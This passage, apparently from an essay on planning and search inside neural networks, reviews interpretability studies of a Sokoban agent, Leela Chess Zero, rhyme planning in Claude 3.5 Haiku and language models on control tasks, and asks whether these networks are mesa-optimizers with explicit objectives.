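Before the agent moves, routes on the map grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appears first, and a longer one then replaces it. In others, a box's route switches to a different target.

To test whether the map affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the solution. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the activations to erase the short route from the map and add the first step of the long one. As a control, they made edits of about the same size using probes with random weights. The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route after these edits.

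| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random probe | 32% | 31% | 4% |

These are strong effects, although the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult standard levels. Their probe for the boxes predicted more than 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck.

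### Time to think

The Sokoban network also plays better when it is given extra computation before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra rounds raise the success rate by 4.7 per cent, and that the rate declines slightly after 16. In the levels it solved only with the extra computation, the agent would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the map of future pushes.

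The network has also learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking the agent in a circle without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. When a circle begins, the plan is worse than at comparable moments in other games, and it improves faster while the agent is circling. Six rounds of forced waiting at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

A searching system should benefit from waiting, but this benefit does not prove that a system is searching. The loops in the tray example also needed several steps to settle, even though they compared no alternatives.

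### Does the network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues use essentially the definition of search given earlier, and in 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not meet it. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the amount of waiting that a level needed did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines in that level. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search from both ends at once, but their evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists of examples.

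A later study took the mechanism apart. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the planned paths of the boxes and the agent. Wiping the memory of these channels at each step cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. The connections between them do the planning:

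- Some connections copy a planned push onto the next square in the same direction, or round a corner.
- Obstacles produce negative activity. The same connections carry it back along the path, which erases routes that lead nowhere.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

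The copying connections mirror how a push moves a box, so they are a small world model even by Kennaway's definition. They also generalize to larger boards. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer. There is a good case for calling its computation search, because it holds several partial plans at once, drops some of them, and one of the remaining plans determines the move.

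The case for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. Training penalised every step, but the activity along a path does not reflect its length. The network tends to select short routes because they finish growing first. If routes grow by one square a round from each end, a route of 6 squares joins up after 3 rounds and one of 10 squares after 5, so the short route can start suppressing the long one earlier. If something delayed the short route by 3 rounds, the network would select the long one. A planner that scored complete routes by length would wait for both and still choose the short one. The researchers used this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

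So the network may have no score whose sign an experimenter could reverse, as a chess program does. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that activity on a path works rather like a value, since it spreads from the targets and decides between rival routes. This is reasonable, but it uses "explicitly represented" very loosely. The network seems to search without a ranking objective, although the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both.

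### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a search program. The network also plays well on its own, choosing each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether it looks ahead during that pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In their main example, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then mates by moving a rook to the edge of the board.

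Researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time in a chess network with activity from a slightly altered position. At one of the middle layers, replacing the activity on the square where the rook would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 over all the puzzles, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most sensitive of the squares with no special role reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50 to 37 per cent. One component of the network carries information from this future rook square back to the square of the first move. A probe also predicted the player's second move in the winning line, after the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

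Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, so they describe what it does as look-ahead and leave open whether it searches. Unlike the network that plays Sokoban, this one was trained to predict the moves that a search program preferred, which may have led it to do some of the program's computation internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later identified more of the components involved.

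Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Using the earlier study's criteria, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the right move after an intermediate layer but got it wrong in its final output, compared with 23,601 that it solved.

The network still looks ahead normally in the puzzles it fails. The future squares matter, and a probe can read the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But the last layers favour safe, quiet moves, and the right answer is often a sacrifice. When the researchers edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit made the network solve 519 it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved.

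The network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that searches would play the move with the better estimate. In these positions the network behaves more like a set of competing systems, one of which can override the others. Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the preference for safety works inside the network, but their result suggests that finding a planner in a network is not enough to show that the planner controls what the network does.

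### Rhymes and set points

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented possible last words for that line, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

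The planned word works rather like a reference value, since the model finds other words that lead up to whichever ending is active. We would also expect two candidates at once if the model were searching, but their presence does not show that it compared the lines they would lead to. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this type hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their account of the Sokoban network's connections applies to every input.

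In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models could keep one or more quantities near a target over many turns in simple simulations, as a body does with glucose. The models understood the task and often did well for many turns, but in long runs they tended to drift, ignoring the target or pushing one quantity ever higher at the expense of the others.

A thermostat keeps its set point however long it runs, so these results are poor evidence that the models have a stable internal reference value. The models got their targets from the prompt, and the failures suggest that the prompt influences behaviour less as a run gets longer. The results cover only behaviour, so they do not show what changed inside the models.

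### Running the test on a network

The test for the controlled variable is in one respect easier to run on a network than on an animal. An experimenter can record a network's actions, restart it from exactly the same state, and replay those actions under a disturbance. The replay shows how far the variable moves when nothing opposes the disturbance.

Suppose a language model has to keep the water level in a tank at 50. Each turn it adds or removes water, and then a random inflow or leak changes the level, typically by about 3 units. If the experimenter replays actions recorded in a run without disturbances, the random changes add up, and after 100 turns the level is typically about 30 units away from 50 (3 × √100). If the model corrects the whole error every turn, the level stays about 3 units away. Making the gauge read 5 units too high would show whether the model controls the reading or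 uses some other information about the level. Hiding the gauge should stop the model from controlling the level.

Changing any activations that encode the 50 would test whether the network stores it as a reference value. Long runs drift, which is a reason to repeat all these measurements late in a run as well as early.

In the maze experiments, Mini and colleagues already carried out several steps of the test. They moved the cheese, made the network unable to detect it, and checked the corner as an alternative target. A further step would be to edit the channels so that the agent goes to an empty square, then repeatedly push it away. The outcome is hard to predict because the network never had to stay anywhere during training, where every episode ended when the agent reached the cheese.

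The 2024 Sokoban study contains something even closer to a disturbance. Edits to a box's direction usually failed if they would have got the box stuck. When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. By the logic of the test, the network may be controlling something like whether the puzzle can still be solved. Taufeeque and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. They edited only one square of the map at a time, so the rest of the old plan remained and conflicted with the edit. Editing the whole route at once would help decide between these explanations.

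Even a clear pass would not rule out a planner that looks at the board before every move.

### When the search is in the text

The networks that play Sokoban and chess compute entirely in their activations. An agent based on a language model can also write out plans, read them back and choose between them. The text can serve as the memory for a search, so the whole system can search even if the network does not compare options while producing any single word.

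Sandmann and colleagues, following the AI researcher François Chollet, describe reasoning models as policies that guide a search through possible chains of thought. They add that training on the successful chains feeds the results back into the network. The network may then learn to do in one pass what it first did by searching in text, just as Leela's network learned from its search program.

A language model can propose one idea after another without searching broadly. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gave language models optimization problems in which they repeatedly proposed a solution and saw its score. Their next proposal was always close to the best one so far, whatever the prompt. This worked well when there were many good solutions, but when the best solutions were isolated, the models did worse than a standard evolutionary algorithm. Combining a model with a tree search made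 it explore much more widely. Without the tree search, the models behaved a little like Powers's bacterium, which keeps swimming in the same direction while things improve, but they seldom did the equivalent of tumbling to face a new direction.

*InferenceBench* (2026) describes a similar habit in AI agents that had two hours to make a language model run more efficiently on a server. In 63 of 180 runs, the agent produced no valid result. Most of these agents committed to one type of server software, and none clearly went back to an earlier, simpler version after an experiment failed. These findings cover only the unsuccessful runs, so agents that did well may have backtracked more.

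Written plans also make it hard for experimenters to tell where an agent makes its choice, which may happen in the text, in the activations or in both. Suppose an agent writes down two options, argues for the first and takes it. An experimenter could rewrite the argument to favour the second. If the agent then takes the second option, the text affected the choice. If it still takes the first, the network had probably already chosen in its activations, and the text was mostly a report of that choice.

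A goal given as an instruction, such as "keep the tank at 50", is a reference value that anyone can read and change, which is much easier than finding one among millions of activations. But the network may also have acquired a separate internal target in training or earlier in the run. To find out, an experimenter could change the instruction to 60, keep disturbing the tank, and see whether the agent holds the level at 60 or lets it slip back towards 50.
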